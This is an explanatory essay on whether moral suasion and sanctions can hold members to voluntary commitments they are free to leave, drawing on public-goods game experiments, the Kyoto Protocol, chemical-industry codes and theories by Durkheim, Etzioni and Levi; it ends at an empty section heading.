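# Enforcing voluntary commitments when members are free to leave

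## Voluntary commitments, moral suasion, sanctions and exit

A voluntary commitment is a public promise to follow a standard that no law required the promiser to accept. Firms make such promises through trade associations, as American chemical manufacturers did with Responsible Care, their environmental and safety programme. States make them when they join treaties. AI developers make them in safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. All of these promises raise the question of whether moral suasion alone can keep members to a burdensome standard when each is free to leave.

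Members will keep almost any promise that requires nothing of them. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) gives the example of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). All but four states belonged to it and every member complied, but it did not require anyone to cut emissions.

### The terms

Suppose twelve households around a small lake promise one another not to run motorboats on Sundays. All of them like the quiet, but a few would also like to water-ski. No law forbids Sunday boating, and any household can withdraw from the promise by writing to the others.

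*Moral suasion* is an attempt to change conduct by appealing to what is right or to what someone promised, without material reward or penalty. For example, a neighbour who sees someone untie a boat on Sunday might call across, "we did agree on this". Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2014), in *Do the Right Thing*, also count sermons against sin and requests to be a team player at work as moral suasion.

A *sanction* is a penalty that the group imposes on a member for breaking the standard. It may be informal, as when the neighbours name the water-skiers at the summer meeting or stop asking them to dinner. A formal sanction is a fine, a suspension or an expulsion, as when the lake association takes back their key to the shared boathouse. Real associations occasionally impose formal sanctions. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that the American association of chemical distributors suspended several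 companies that missed a self-assessment deadline. In 1995 it expelled three more that refused to let an outside verifier look at their environmental policies.

Moral suasion is hard to separate from informal sanctions. A private reminder appeals to the offender's promise, but the same reminder given at a meeting also lowers the offender's standing somewhat. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how a trade association can embarrass a lagging firm by revealing its record to a closed meeting of chief executives. They class such pressure among "social sanctions"; the "sanctions" in their title are explicit penalties. A programme that relied on embarrassment would therefore not test moral suasion alone.

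A household *participates* as long as the promise binds it, and it *complies* when it keeps the promise. *Exit* means ending the obligation openly. *Free riding* means enjoying a benefit that others make sacrifices to produce without contributing one's own share, as a household does when it enjoys its neighbours' quiet on Sunday morning and water-skis that afternoon.

Participation and compliance can move in opposite directions. Suppose three of the twelve households break the rule every week by running a motor on Sunday, so compliance is 75 per cent. The neighbours complain, and the three resign. Compliance among the remaining nine is now 100 per cent, but the lake is as noisy as before because the three households still run their motors.

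Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a country has to comply only with treaties to which it is a party, and that its legal duty to comply ends once it has given sufficient notice of withdrawal. He therefore argues that if nothing deters states from staying out, compliance becomes moot.

### Why keeping the promise does not pay

The households would all prefer a quiet lake to a noisy one, but they still need a promise. A simple game from Dal Bó and Dal Bó's experiments shows why. Two players have 10 points each, and each decides how many to keep and how many to put in a joint account. The experimenter multiplies the joint account by 1.4 and splits it equally between the two players, regardless of who contributed.

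If both players contribute everything, the account holds 20 points, which become 28, and each player ends with 14. If neither contributes, each ends with the original 10. If only one contributes, the account's 10 points become 14 and each player receives 7. The contributor then ends with 7 points, and the other player, who kept the original 10, ends with 17.

| | B contributes 10 | B keeps 10 |
|---|---|---|
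| **A contributes 10** | A gets 14, B gets 14 | A gets 7, B gets 17 |
| **A keeps 10** | A gets 17, B gets 7 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If B contributes, A gets 14 by contributing and 17 by keeping. If B keeps, A gets 7 by contributing and 10 by keeping. Keeping earns A 3 points more in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B faces the same choice, so both keep their points and finish with 10, although both could have had 14 by contributing.

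The 3 points follow from the general formula. If A contributes *a* points and B contributes *b*, A ends with 10 − *a* + 0.7(*a* + *b*), which simplifies to 10 − 0.3*a* + 0.7*b*. Each point A contributes lowers A's total by 0.3 and raises B's by 0.7, so the pair gains overall. The outcome in which both keep everything is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

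All of this assumes that players care only about their own points. Moral suasion can work only on people who care, or might come to care, about something else as well. In this game, contributing means giving up 3 points, so an appeal succeeds if acting on it is worth more than that to the person who hears it. A sanction can also work on a selfish player, since a guaranteed fine of more than 3 points for keeping everything would make contributing the better choice. But this works only if the player has to stay and pay it. Neither player in the game can leave, so in that respect it is a poor model of a voluntary commitment.

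The problem gets worse as the group grows. If ten people play by the same rule, with the joint account multiplied by 1.4 and split ten ways, each point returns only 0.14 to the person who gave it, so a player who contributes all 10 points loses 8.6. If everyone contributed all 10, each would still end up with 14. The classic source on this free-rider problem is Mancur Olson's theory of collective action.

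In *The Free Rider Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Cullity writes that the incentive to free-ride arises when what each member receives depends mainly on how much the others contribute, a member is likely to lose more than they gain by contributing, and one member's decision has little effect on what the others do. The last condition is the easiest to doubt. Dal Bó and Dal Bó came close to it in the laboratory by giving each player a new, randomly chosen partner every round, which left little chance to repay a partner for generosity or meanness. Twelve neighbours on a lake or a handful of large firms, by contrast, watch one another, so one defection may well set off others. Barrett similarly argues that regional agreements between states are easier to sustain than global ones, partly because few countries are involved and partly because neighbours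 deal with each other often enough to return favours.

The incentive is the same whether a standard requires members to give something or to hold back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes contributing resources from accepting constraints, such as limits on pollution. The lake promise is a constraint, as is a company's promise not to release a product until it has passed certain tests. In such cases, the member "puts in the joint account" the profit or pleasure it goes without.

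### Shared benefits and member-only benefits

Whether anyone joins or stays depends a good deal on who receives the benefits. Some benefits reach outsiders as fully as members, and economists call the extreme case a public good. Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* defines a public good partly as one whose benefit can be extended to one more person at no cost. It is also impossible, or nearly so, to exclude anyone. Examples include a quiet lake, for everyone who lives on its shore, and a safer world, for everybody.

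Firms in an industry also share a reputation. King and Lenox cite polls which found that Americans did not distinguish individual chemical companies from the industry as a whole, unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. If careful firms improve that reputation, a careless firm benefits too, whether or not it has signed a commitment. Nash observes that a trade association's lobbying also benefits firms that never joined.

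A *member-only benefit* is an advantage that a member loses on leaving or being expelled. Examples include the boathouse key, a certificate, access to shared data, and the training, market information and group discounts that Nash lists among the services of trade associations. Voluntary environmental programmes commonly produce both member-only and shared benefits. In the economic model in *Green clubs* (van't Veld and Kotchen, 2011), firms that join a programme gain a reputation from which it can exclude others, and they also produce an environmental public good by meeting its standard. Reputation itself can be shared or member-only. All chemical firms share the good name of "the chemical industry", but only a programme's members have the right to print its logo on their letterhead.

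If a certificate worth 4 points is added to the two-player game and only contributors receive it, contributing yields 18 against 17 when the other player contributes, and 11 against 10 when the other does not, so each player does better by contributing. But if every player who signs a promise to contribute gets the certificate, and nobody checks what the signatories do, keeping the 10 points is again worth 3 more, because signatories receive the 4 points either way. Such a benefit encourages players to join but gives them no reason to comply. It may even attract poor performers, who, as King and Lenox note, can join to disguise their records.

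International trade is a case where membership brought a large benefit that members could lose. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled that they broke its rules. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including Florida citrus, and the United States lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the retaliation took effect. Barrett stresses that the United States never contemplated leaving the organization during the dispute. He attributes this to the low trade barriers that members enjoy and could deny to a country outside.

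### Withdrawing, rewriting, cheating and never joining

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialized countries, allows a country to leave by giving a year's written notice once the treaty has been in force for that country for three years. According to the UNFCCC's *Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol* (2014), a note by the treaty's secretariat, Canada gave notice on 15 December 2011 and left on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the end of the five-year period to which its limit applied.

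Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, told parliament that the country was invoking its "legal right to formally withdraw" from the Kyoto Protocol. IISD (2011), a policy institute, reported that he also said the decision formalized the government's refusal, stated since 2006, to implement the treaty. Physics Today's *Canada to withdraw from Kyoto Protocol* (2011) gives his estimate that meeting the obligations would have cost $13.6 billion. To leave, Canada had to send a letter and wait a year, but the secretariat thought it unclear whether some reporting duties from before the withdrawal would still apply afterwards.

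The other option is to rewrite one's own promise. Canada's government adopted a softer domestic aim, to slow the growth of emissions, but its treaty target stayed the same because Canada could not change it alone. A company that has published its own policy, however, can weaken a clause without anyone else's agreement and still appear in every list of companies that have such a policy. A count of participants will not show the change, so someone has to compare the old text with the new one.

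A member that secretly fails to comply is in breach but has not exited, because it is still bound by the commitment and pretends to meet it. King and Lenox describe firms that adopt a standard on paper and shirk the work behind it. If outsiders cannot observe what each firm does, membership makes good and bad performers look alike. Inspection is the natural remedy for hidden breach, but it does much less about exit, which happens openly, and stricter inspection may lead a firm in breach to resign. Nash reports that some members of the chemical manufacturers' association were said to have resigned when it pressed them to improve.

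Moral suasion can appeal to what is right and to what a party has promised, but only the first appeal applies to a party that never joined. Critics could argue that the United States should cut emissions because it was right, but not because the Kyoto Protocol obliged it to, since it had not ratified the treaty. Not every outsider is a free rider. Barrett notes that some countries damage a shared environment but have no interest in protecting it, so they are not taking a benefit they value at others' expense. He also counts it as free riding when every interested country signs a treaty that requires too little of all of them.

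### What a perfect compliance record can hide

All 36 countries that took part in full in the Kyoto Protocol's first period, 2008 to 2012, complied with it, according to the final figures reviewed by Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*. The treaty had set targets for 38 countries, but two did not take part in full. Nine of the 36 emitted more than they had promised and made up the difference through the treaty's flexibility mechanisms, which let countries trade emission allowances and credits.

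The missing two were the United States and Canada. By Barrett's figures, Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30 per cent above its target. If Canada had stayed, missed the target and bought no credits, the compliance rate would have been 36 out of 37, or 97 per cent. Its departure took the country most likely to fail out of the count but did not reduce emissions.

The absence of the United States and Canada explains only part of this record. Shishlov and colleagues calculate that the participating countries together beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, and that American and Canadian participation would have reduced the margin by only about 1 billion. A larger part of the explanation is that many members had promised little that was hard to deliver. Surplus allowances, known as "hot air" and held mainly by Russia and other former communist economies, came to an estimated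 2.2 billion tonnes a year in the same study.

A high compliance rate can mean that a group holds its members to a demanding standard, that reluctant members have left, or that the group never demanded much. Barrett therefore asks that a climate treaty do three things at once: get countries to join, get them to comply, and require substantial cuts. Negotiators often give up some of one to get more of another. After the United States announced that it would not ratify, Canada and Japan refused to ratify unless they received generous credit for the carbon that their forests and land absorb. The other parties agreed, which weakened the treaty's effect on emissions but kept both countries in it, although Canada later left.

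## How far moral appeals work, with and without punishment

A moral appeal can change conduct in two ways. It can change what the hearer wants to do, which Dal Bó and Dal Bó call a preference effect, or what the hearer expects others to do, which they call an expectation effect. A household on the lake that hears "we did agree on this" may feel worse about water-skiing on a Sunday, whatever its neighbours do. It may also expect the neighbours, who heard the same words, to leave their boats tied up, and so be more willing to do the same.

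A small addition to the two-player contribution game makes the difference exact. A player loses 0.3 points net for each point they give. Suppose they also consider some amount a decent contribution, and each point they fall short of it feels as bad as losing *w* points. Up to that amount, giving one more point changes their position by *w* − 0.3, so they give the decent amount if *w* is above 0.3 and nothing if it is below. An appeal has a preference effect when it raises *w*, say from 0.2 to 0.4, or raises the decent amount, say from 4 points to 10.

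The expectation effect occurs only when a player cares what the partner does. Suppose a player thinks it is decent to match the partner's contribution and has a *w* of 0.4. If an appeal leads this player to expect 6 points from the partner instead of 2, the player will give 6 instead of 2, even though *w* stays at 0.4.

An expectation is the more fragile of the two, because the next round tests it. A player who gave 6 points expecting the partner to do the same soon learns whether the partner did.

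### Five messages on a screen

Dal Bó and Dal Bó first tested moral appeals on 320 students at the University of California, Berkeley. The students played the contribution game for 20 rounds in groups of eight, with a new random partner from the group each time. After round 10 the computer picked one of five messages and showed it to all eight members of a group.

Two of the messages were moral. The golden-rule message told students that an action is moral if it treats others the way they would like others to treat them. The utilitarian message called an action moral if it maximizes the sum of everyone's payoffs. Both added that this meant putting all 10 points in the joint account. A plain suggestion recommended the same 10 points but gave no moral reason, so that the researchers could see how far students were just obliging the experimenter. A self-regarding message described game theory's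 assumption that rational individuals maximize their own payoffs, which here meant giving nothing. The remaining groups saw a blank message.

Contributions fell during the first ten rounds, as they usually do in such games. The golden rule message then raised them from 1.11 points to 4.38, and the utilitarian message raised them from 2.47 to 4.97. But the plain suggestion also raised them, from 1.77 to 3.70. Even the blank message brought a small rise, which the researchers attributed to the fresh start after a pause.

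| Message | Change from round 10 to round 11 | Change in average from rounds 1–10 to rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Golden rule | +3.27 | +0.01 |
| Utilitarian | +2.50 | +0.37 |
| Plain suggestion | +1.93 | −0.84 |
| Blank | +0.54 | −0.82 |
| Self-regarding | −0.09 | −1.08 |

Much of the immediate jump therefore had little to do with morality. In round 11, the golden rule raised contributions significantly more than the plain suggestion did, but the utilitarian message did not. The effect of giving a moral reason is clearer over the whole second half. Groups that had read the plain suggestion contributed about as much on average as the blank groups, while both moral messages kept average contributions near their earlier level. This advantage faded, and in the last rounds the groups with moral messages no longer gave significantly more than the others.

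### Separating the two effects

To test whether expectations mattered, Dal Bó and Dal Bó weakened them. They ran the game again with 136 students, but the computer now chose either the blank message or the golden rule separately for each student. Everyone knew that any other group member had at most an even chance of seeing the same message, so a student who read the golden rule had less reason to think that the partner had read it too. Contributions after the golden rule rose by 1.52 points in the next round, less than half the 3.27 points of the original experiment. After the blank message, the two experiments hardly differed.

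The researchers then tested whether the message still had an effect when expectations were held fixed. They truthfully told half of 264 new students that their next partner had seen a blank message and did not know which message the student had seen. Within that half, students who read the golden rule raised their contributions by 2.10 points, compared with 0.26 for those who saw a blank message. The partners had read nothing that would make them more generous, so the golden rule must have changed what its readers wanted to do. The researchers allowed only one round after the message. With more rounds, a student might have treated a partner well in the hope that others in the group would pass on the good treatment and the student would eventually benefit.

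Both effects exist, but these figures are a poor guide to their relative size. The golden rule had a larger effect when the partner had certainly not read it (2.10 points) than when the partner might have read it (1.52 points). If expectations help, the second figure should be the larger one. The discrepancy may be due entirely to the two experiments using different students and games of different length.

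Still, the expectation effect has a practical use. Dal Bó and Dal Bó recommend that an organization make sure all its members know that everyone is receiving the same appeal. On the lake, reading a reminder aloud at the summer meeting should do more than sending twelve private letters with the same wording.

### Appeals that wear out

Dal Bó and Dal Bó suggest that the students' generosity may have faded because willing players gave up after meeting partners who kept their points. A player in this game could protest only by contributing less. Since partners changed every round, the protest usually fell on somebody else, who might then protest in turn.

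But appeals can also become less effective where nobody sees what the others are doing. Ito, Ida and Tanaka (2018), in *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives*, compared an appeal with a price in a field experiment on 691 households in the Kyoto area of Japan. They randomly assigned 154 households to the appeal and 384 to the price, and kept 153 as a control group. Smart meters recorded each household's electricity use every half hour through the summer of 2012 and the following winter.

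Households in the appeal group first learned that society would need to conserve substantial energy when supply was very limited. Then, on the afternoon before a hot summer or cold winter weekday, they received a text message asking them to use less electricity during the next day's three peak hours. The price group learned that electricity in those hours would cost 65, 85 or 105 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of about 25. The researchers repeated this on 15 summer days and 21 winter days, which they grouped into cycles of three. The table gives the percentage reduction in peak-hour use compared with the control group.

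| Cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal, summer | 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | | |
| Price, summer | 17 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 | | |
| Appeal, winter | 8 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Price, winter | 17 | 19 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The appeal worked for about three days. From the second cycle on, the difference from the control group was too small to distinguish from chance. After a break of about three months, the full 8 per cent effect returned, then disappeared just as quickly. Psychologists call this habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus.

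The price effect weakened a little towards the end of the summer, possibly because the last cycle fell in September, when Japanese households use less air conditioning and so have less to cut. The effect grew with the price, from 14 per cent at 65 cents to nearly 17 per cent at 105 cents. For three months after each season's trial ended, the price group kept using about 8 per cent less than the control group in peak hours, while the appeal group returned to normal use immediately.

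Ito and colleagues think the effect lasted because the high prices led people to form new habits. Both groups reported buying more energy-efficient air conditioners than the control group did, by about the same margin, so new appliances do not seem to explain the lasting effect. But the price group also reported using its heaters, computers and washing machines more carefully.

The trial does not cleanly compare a moral appeal with a financial incentive, because the price group's text messages also contained the words "please reduce your electricity usage". A high price is also not strictly a sanction, since a household that paid it had broken no promise. No group received both the public-spirited appeal and the high price, so the trial does not show whether the price would have kept the appeal itself effective.

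The experiment suggests that free riders are only part of the problem. The text messages told households nothing about their neighbours' consumption, so disappointment with other people can hardly explain the decline. An organization that makes an appeal once a year may get the full response every time, but one whose members have to keep a standard every day cannot wait three months for the appeal to regain its effect.

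### Adding a penalty

If willing players stop contributing because they have no other way to protest, giving them one should help. In a further experiment with 136 students, Dal Bó and Dal Bó let each player see the partner's contribution and then reduce the partner's payoff. The punisher gave up a quarter of a point for each point taken away. A partner who kept all 10 points gained 3 by doing so, and the punisher could cancel that gain by giving up 0.75 points. A purely selfish player would never give up points to punish a partner they might not meet again. The students did punish, mostly partners who had given less than the punisher, though some also punished partners who had given more.

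The possibility of punishment raised contributions from the start, but they still fell over the first ten rounds. After round 10, eight groups saw the blank message and nine read the golden rule. The researchers chose the golden rule because its effect had been the least lasting in the original experiment, which made it the harder test.

With punishment available, the golden rule roughly doubled contributions at once, adding 3.11 points, about the same jump as without punishment. But the effect lasted longer with punishment. In round 20, contributions in the golden-rule groups were still 1.93 points, or 62 per cent, above their level in round 10, while those in the blank groups had fallen by a further 0.26 points. Over the whole second half, the golden-rule groups averaged 1.43 points more than in the first half, compared with a gain of 0.01 points for the same message without punishment.

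Cooperation kept declining under penalties alone, and an appeal alone stopped the decline only for a while. The two together kept cooperation higher, though not complete. Based on the percentages, the golden-rule groups gave about 3.1 points in round 10, a little over 6 in round 11 and about 5 in round 20, so after ten rounds with both penalties and the appeal, the average student still kept about half of the endowment.

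The golden-rule groups also punished more after the message than before, even though higher contributions leave less to punish. Dal Bó and Dal Bó suspect that the message made students more inclined to punish a partner for any given contribution, but they did not design the experiment to test this. By chance, the two sets of groups already differed in how much they punished in round 10, before anyone had seen a message. If they are right, an appeal works partly by giving people a standard they feel entitled to enforce.

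Punishment also lowered earnings. Students in this experiment went home with $20.71 on average, compared with $23.18 in the experiment without punishment, even though they had contributed more. Each penalty destroyed points for both the punisher and the punished student, and over 20 rounds these losses evidently exceeded the gains from cooperation.

The evidence for combining moral appeals with punishment is limited for such a well-known result. It comes from one message, 17 groups and ten rounds, and the finding that punishment made the appeal's effect last depends on comparing two separate experiments. But the difference between them is large, and it fits the explanation the researchers had proposed for why the effect faded without punishment.

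### Disapproval that costs nothing

A fine takes money from the offender and also expresses disapproval. In *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003) set out to measure the effect of disapproval alone. Students at Purdue University in the United States and at a university in Lyon, France, played in groups of four for 30 rounds. Each had 20 points per round, and every point put in the group account paid 0.4 points to each of the four members. Keeping everything was again each player's most profitable choice.

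Players could not punish each other in the first ten or last ten rounds. In the middle ten, players in some groups could fine each other by assigning up to ten points to each of the other members. Each point cut the recipient's earnings by 10 per cent and also cost the sender something. Players in other groups could also assign up to ten points, but these only registered disapproval and cost neither the sender nor the recipient anything.

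| Average contribution out of 20 | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that could fine | 6.03 | 11.14 |
| Groups that could only disapprove | 6.55 | 8.97 |

Disapproval worked as well as fines for the first five rounds, but by round 20 the fining groups were clearly ahead. Contributions fell in all 23 groups once both kinds of points were gone, so neither disapproval nor fines created lasting habits like those of the Kyoto households. Part of the initial rise may have been another fresh-start effect, since no group played the middle rounds without points. However, contributions dropped in the last ten rounds, which also began with a fresh start.

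Disapproval's one advantage was that it cost less than fines, which took money from both the sender and the recipient. Groups that fined their members therefore earned less at first than groups that only expressed disapproval. In later rounds the two earned about the same, because contributions rose further under fines and members had less reason to fine one another.

Players typically contributed more in the round after receiving a single fining point. With disapproval points, they raised their contributions, on average, only after receiving more than 15 of the 30 that the other three members could assign. Each member could give at most ten, so at least two had to object. Masclet and colleagues infer that informal disapproval may need some consensus behind it, whereas a single determined member can keep contributions high with fines. They call the link between points and later contributions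 a conjecture, because something else that accompanied the points may have caused the change.

Fining players who had contributed more than average also tended to make them cut back, perhaps in retaliation. Disapproval alone did not have this effect.

The result depended heavily on whether groups stayed together. In three further sessions, the researchers reshuffled the groups after every round so that nobody met the same person twice in succession. Average contributions while disapproval was available were 4.97 points in these sessions, against 8.97 in the stable groups. In a stable group, disapproval can warn offenders that the sender will contribute less next time, when they will still be there to feel the loss. Among strangers, it conveys little more than an opinion. Some people who received many disapproval points there still raised their contributions, which suggests that shame alone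 has some effect.

These points are informal sanctions by the definitions used here. They show that a group can achieve a good deal without money, at least for a while and among people who keep meeting, but not that a private appeal to conscience would have done the same.

### Promises made face to face

In all these experiments, players read a message or sent points but could not discuss what to do or make promises to one another. The best evidence that talk alone can sustain cooperation comes from experiments that let them do so.

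In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) challenged the view that people with a strong temptation to break an agreement cannot credibly commit to it unless an outside power enforces it. This view goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who held that covenants without the sword are only words. They tested it on common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and groundwater basins, where it is hard to keep users out and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. Each user gains by taking more, so together they take too much.

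The experiments compared three arrangements. In the first, participants could talk, either once or repeatedly. In the second, they could not talk but had repeated chances to penalize one another. In the third, they could talk once and had repeated chances to penalize one another.

In laboratory experiments that Ostrom reports in *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, people overharvested when they decided anonymously and could not communicate, but not when they could talk face to face. Standard game theory predicts the overharvesting, but it also predicts that talking will achieve nothing, because a promise changes no payoff and a selfish user who has promised restraint still earns more by taking more. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom adds that communication alone raised the participants' joint earnings. Masclet and colleagues and Dal Bó and Dal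 Bó both cite work by other researchers in which contributions to a joint account rose once the players could communicate.

This is a serious objection to the view that promises without penalties are worthless. It also resembles a trade association or a group of neighbours more closely than a message on a screen does, because people who make a voluntary commitment usually talk to one another.

Talk is more powerful than a printed rule. According to earlier research cited by Dal Bó and Dal Bó, communication works mainly by producing mutual promises and a sense of "us" against outsiders. The golden rule shown on a screen produces neither. Talk also lets a group decide how much restraint it wants from each member, which no general principle can do, and repeated talk lets members renew the agreement after someone has broken it.

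Face-to-face talk therefore combines moral appeal with an informal sanction, because people who give their word in a room and meet there again can expect reproach if they break it. The experiments show that a group can restrain itself without fines or an outside enforcer, but they are weaker evidence that conscience alone is enough.

A similar caution applies to the field evidence. The working-paper version of *Covenants With and Without a Sword* reports that fishers, irrigators and herders have repeatedly organized themselves and made credible commitments without the state enforcing them. But they also watched one another and punished those who broke their word, so these cases don't show that commitments hold without punishment.

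### From students and households to firms

The appeals in the Berkeley and Kyoto experiments came from researchers. At Berkeley, the students knew that a computer had picked the message at random. Dal Bó and Dal Bó arranged this so that nobody could infer from the message how the game was going. A real appeal nearly always reveals something about how others are behaving. When a trade association writes to its members about the importance of keeping their promises, they may well conclude that some members are breaking theirs. The appeal could then lower members' expectations of one another.

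The effect of a moral appeal may also depend on who sends it and how soon people act on it. Dal Bó and Dal Bó review several field experiments in which tax authorities' moral appeals to pay had no effect. They suggest that taxpayers may suspect the authority of self-interest because it is trying to collect their money. They also note that taxpayers may file long after the appeal, whereas the students in their own experiment acted within moments. A firm that signs a safety standard this year may likewise not face its first expensive decision under it until much later.

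The laboratory stakes were tiny. At Berkeley, 12 points were worth a dollar, so a student who contributed everything gave up 25 cents a round. In the formula at the start, an appeal has to raise *w* above the cost of complying. The experiments show only that a sentence on a screen can do this for some people when that cost is very small.

All the subjects also decided for themselves or their own households, whereas a manager who is moved by an appeal has to persuade colleagues and answer to owners who never heard it. On the other hand, large firms in one industry know one another and expect to keep meeting, so they are more like the stable groups of Masclet and colleagues than the strangers. The experiments do not show which of these differences matters more.

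The players in the laboratory games also could not leave, whereas a firm in a voluntary agreement can resign. A Berkeley student who had just lost points to an angry partner had to play the next round, and the members of a stable group in Lyon faced the same three critics every round.

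## What sociological theory says about combining suasion with sanctions

In the Berkeley experiment, the golden rule kept contributions up for longer when players could also punish one another. Social theorists had disagreed about combining moral appeals with punishment for decades before the experiment. One long-standing view is that punishment strengthens people's commitment to a rule. A rival view is that force and moral appeals weaken each other when an organization uses both on the same people.

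### Punishment and the people who comply

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim thought punishment mattered most to people who had no intention of breaking the rule, more than to the offender or potential imitators, whom people usually see as its targets. In *The Division of Labor in Society* (1933; first published in French in 1893), he starts from the premise that members of a society share strong moral sentiments and that a crime is an act that offends them. As he puts it in a passage quoted in *Durkheim on Crime and Punishment in The Division of Labour in Society* (2014), "it is a crime because we condemn it". His other premise is that a shared sentiment weakens if people can offend it without being punished. He concludes that punishment keeps the sentiment alive among everyone else, even when it neither reforms the offender nor deters anyone.

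Households on the lake that keep their promise to leave their boats tied up on Sundays notice what happens to one that breaks it. They may decide that the promise has lapsed if nobody reacts, but they learn that it still holds if the association takes back the offender's boathouse key. The theory therefore predicts that unpunished breaches will reduce compliance among the faithful members, even though their own gain from water-skiing has not changed.

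Durkheim (1982) adds in *The Rules of Sociological Method* that punishment cancels the harm a crime does to society only if it "functions regularly". A trade association that expels one member in ten years and overlooks other violations would not meet that condition.

Durkheim thought punishment would remain necessary even if people behaved well. He imagined a society of saints, where nobody commits what outsiders would call a crime. Small faults would cause as much scandal there as ordinary offences do elsewhere, and the saints would punish them as crimes. Similarly, once a programme has got rid of its worst offenders, its members may begin to quarrel over small faults such as late paperwork.

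The first premise, shared sentiment, is the weak point for voluntary commitments. Firms may sign the same standard for different reasons, and if they share no sentiment, they may see an expulsion as a dispute between competitors. *Durkheim's Sociology of Punishment and Punishment Today* maintains that punishment still produces moral agreement in modern societies, though the routine work of controlling crime mostly hides this effect. *Durkheim's Theory of Punishment*, a critique, argues that his arguments are often incoherent and arbitrarily close off important questions about punishment.

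### Three kinds of power

The American sociologist Amitai Etzioni wanted to know why members of organizations obey their superiors. In *Compliance as a Comparative Base*, a chapter of his 1961 book on complex organizations, he observes that superiors can reward or deprive people by physical, material or symbolic means. He calls a member's attitude to that power "involvement", which ranges from alienation to commitment. Each kind of power fits one kind of involvement.

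| Power | Means | Involvement it fits | Typical organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Force, confinement, or the threat of them | Alienated: the member is hostile | Prison |
| Material | Pay and other goods | Calculating: the member weighs gains and losses | Business firm |
| Normative | Esteem, symbols, appeals to shared values | Moral: the member believes in the purpose | Church |

His argument against mixing them runs roughly as follows:

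1. Moral appeals work only on members who feel some commitment to the organization.
2. Force makes the people subjected to it hostile.
3. Hostile members do not respond to moral appeals.
4. **Therefore** an organization that emphasizes force and moral appeals at the same time, with the same people, will find that each weakens the other.

Etzioni predicted that most organizations will specialize in one kind of power. A prison that tries to reform inmates by appealing to their better nature should mostly fail, because the same staff also lock them in. He knew of exceptions, such as combat units, which rely on both patriotism and harsh discipline.

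It is unclear how far this applies to a voluntary programme, since no trade association uses physical force on its members. A fine is material power in this scheme because it takes money, while expulsion takes away both material benefits and standing. However, Etzioni also thought that material incentives make idealistic appeals less fruitful. On his theory, a firm that joined out of conviction should become resentful or start weighing costs and benefits when threatened with a fine, and either reaction would make it less responsive to appeals.

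Etzioni was also writing about superiors and subordinates. In the Dal Bó experiment, appeals and punishment reinforced each other, but the punishment came from other players who had no authority over the offender. The result therefore fits poorly with his theory but does not refute it.

### Taxpayers who do not want to be suckers

Governments collect most taxes without using force, and they could never force everyone to pay. The political scientist Margaret Levi introduced the term *quasi-voluntary compliance* for this in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). Compliance is voluntary because people choose to pay, but only quasi-voluntary because the state punishes those it catches not paying.

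She assumes that many people will pay their share for something they value, but refuse to be the only ones who do. She concludes that they will pay as long as they trust both the government and other taxpayers to keep their side of the bargain. Sanctions matter to these willing taxpayers partly as a guarantee that others are not exploiting them. If they see tax evaders go unpunished, the theory predicts that they will start to evade tax too, even when their own risk of punishment is unchanged.

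Levi, Tyler and Sacks (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, add that people are more likely to obey a government they consider legitimate, meaning that they accept its right to govern. They distinguish quasi-voluntary compliance with taxes and enlistment from voluntary acts such as voting. Scholz, another political scientist, later extended Levi's idea to paying personal income tax. *The Logic of Reciprocity* cites studies that found the same pattern outside government, where people matched what others did when giving to charity, dropping litter and waiting in line.

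The two-player contribution game can show how much trust such a person needs. The player described earlier wants to match the partner's contribution and feels each point of shortfall as a loss of 0.4 points. Keeping all 10 points while the partner contributes 10 earns this player 17 points, but it feels like 13. If both contribute all 10, each earns 14, so this player would rather cooperate than exploit a cooperative partner. Heckathorn (1996), in *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*, calls this an assurance game because each player will cooperate if assured that the other will.

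Let *p* be the chance that the partner contributes. Contributing is then worth 14*p* + 7(1 − *p*), and keeping is worth 13*p* + 10(1 − *p*). Contributing is better only if *p* is above three-quarters.

Whether a group can meet that threshold depends on how many free riders it contains. According to *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), Chester Bowles concluded from his work at the American price-control office during the Second World War that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would probably comply, but only if the threat of punishing the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. The share of free riders was higher in a laboratory experiment by Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, cited in *What Are the Perils of Voluntary Compliance*. About a third of the subjects were free riders, and about half cooperated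 if others did.

With Bowles's numbers, a conditional player who trusts everyone except the evaders puts *p* at 95 per cent and contributes. With the laboratory numbers, at most two-thirds of players will ever contribute, which is below the three-quarters threshold, so the conditional players do not contribute either.

Adding a fine of 2 points for keeping everything would not change what the free riders do, because keeping would still earn them 1 point more than contributing. But it would reduce the value of keeping to 11*p* + 8(1 − *p*) for the conditional players, who would then contribute if *p* is above one-quarter. A penalty too small to deter selfish members can therefore still sustain cooperation among the rest. This calculation assumes that the fine does not weaken the conditional players' dislike of exploiting others, and Etzioni's theory gives a reason to doubt that.

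### The enforcement pyramid

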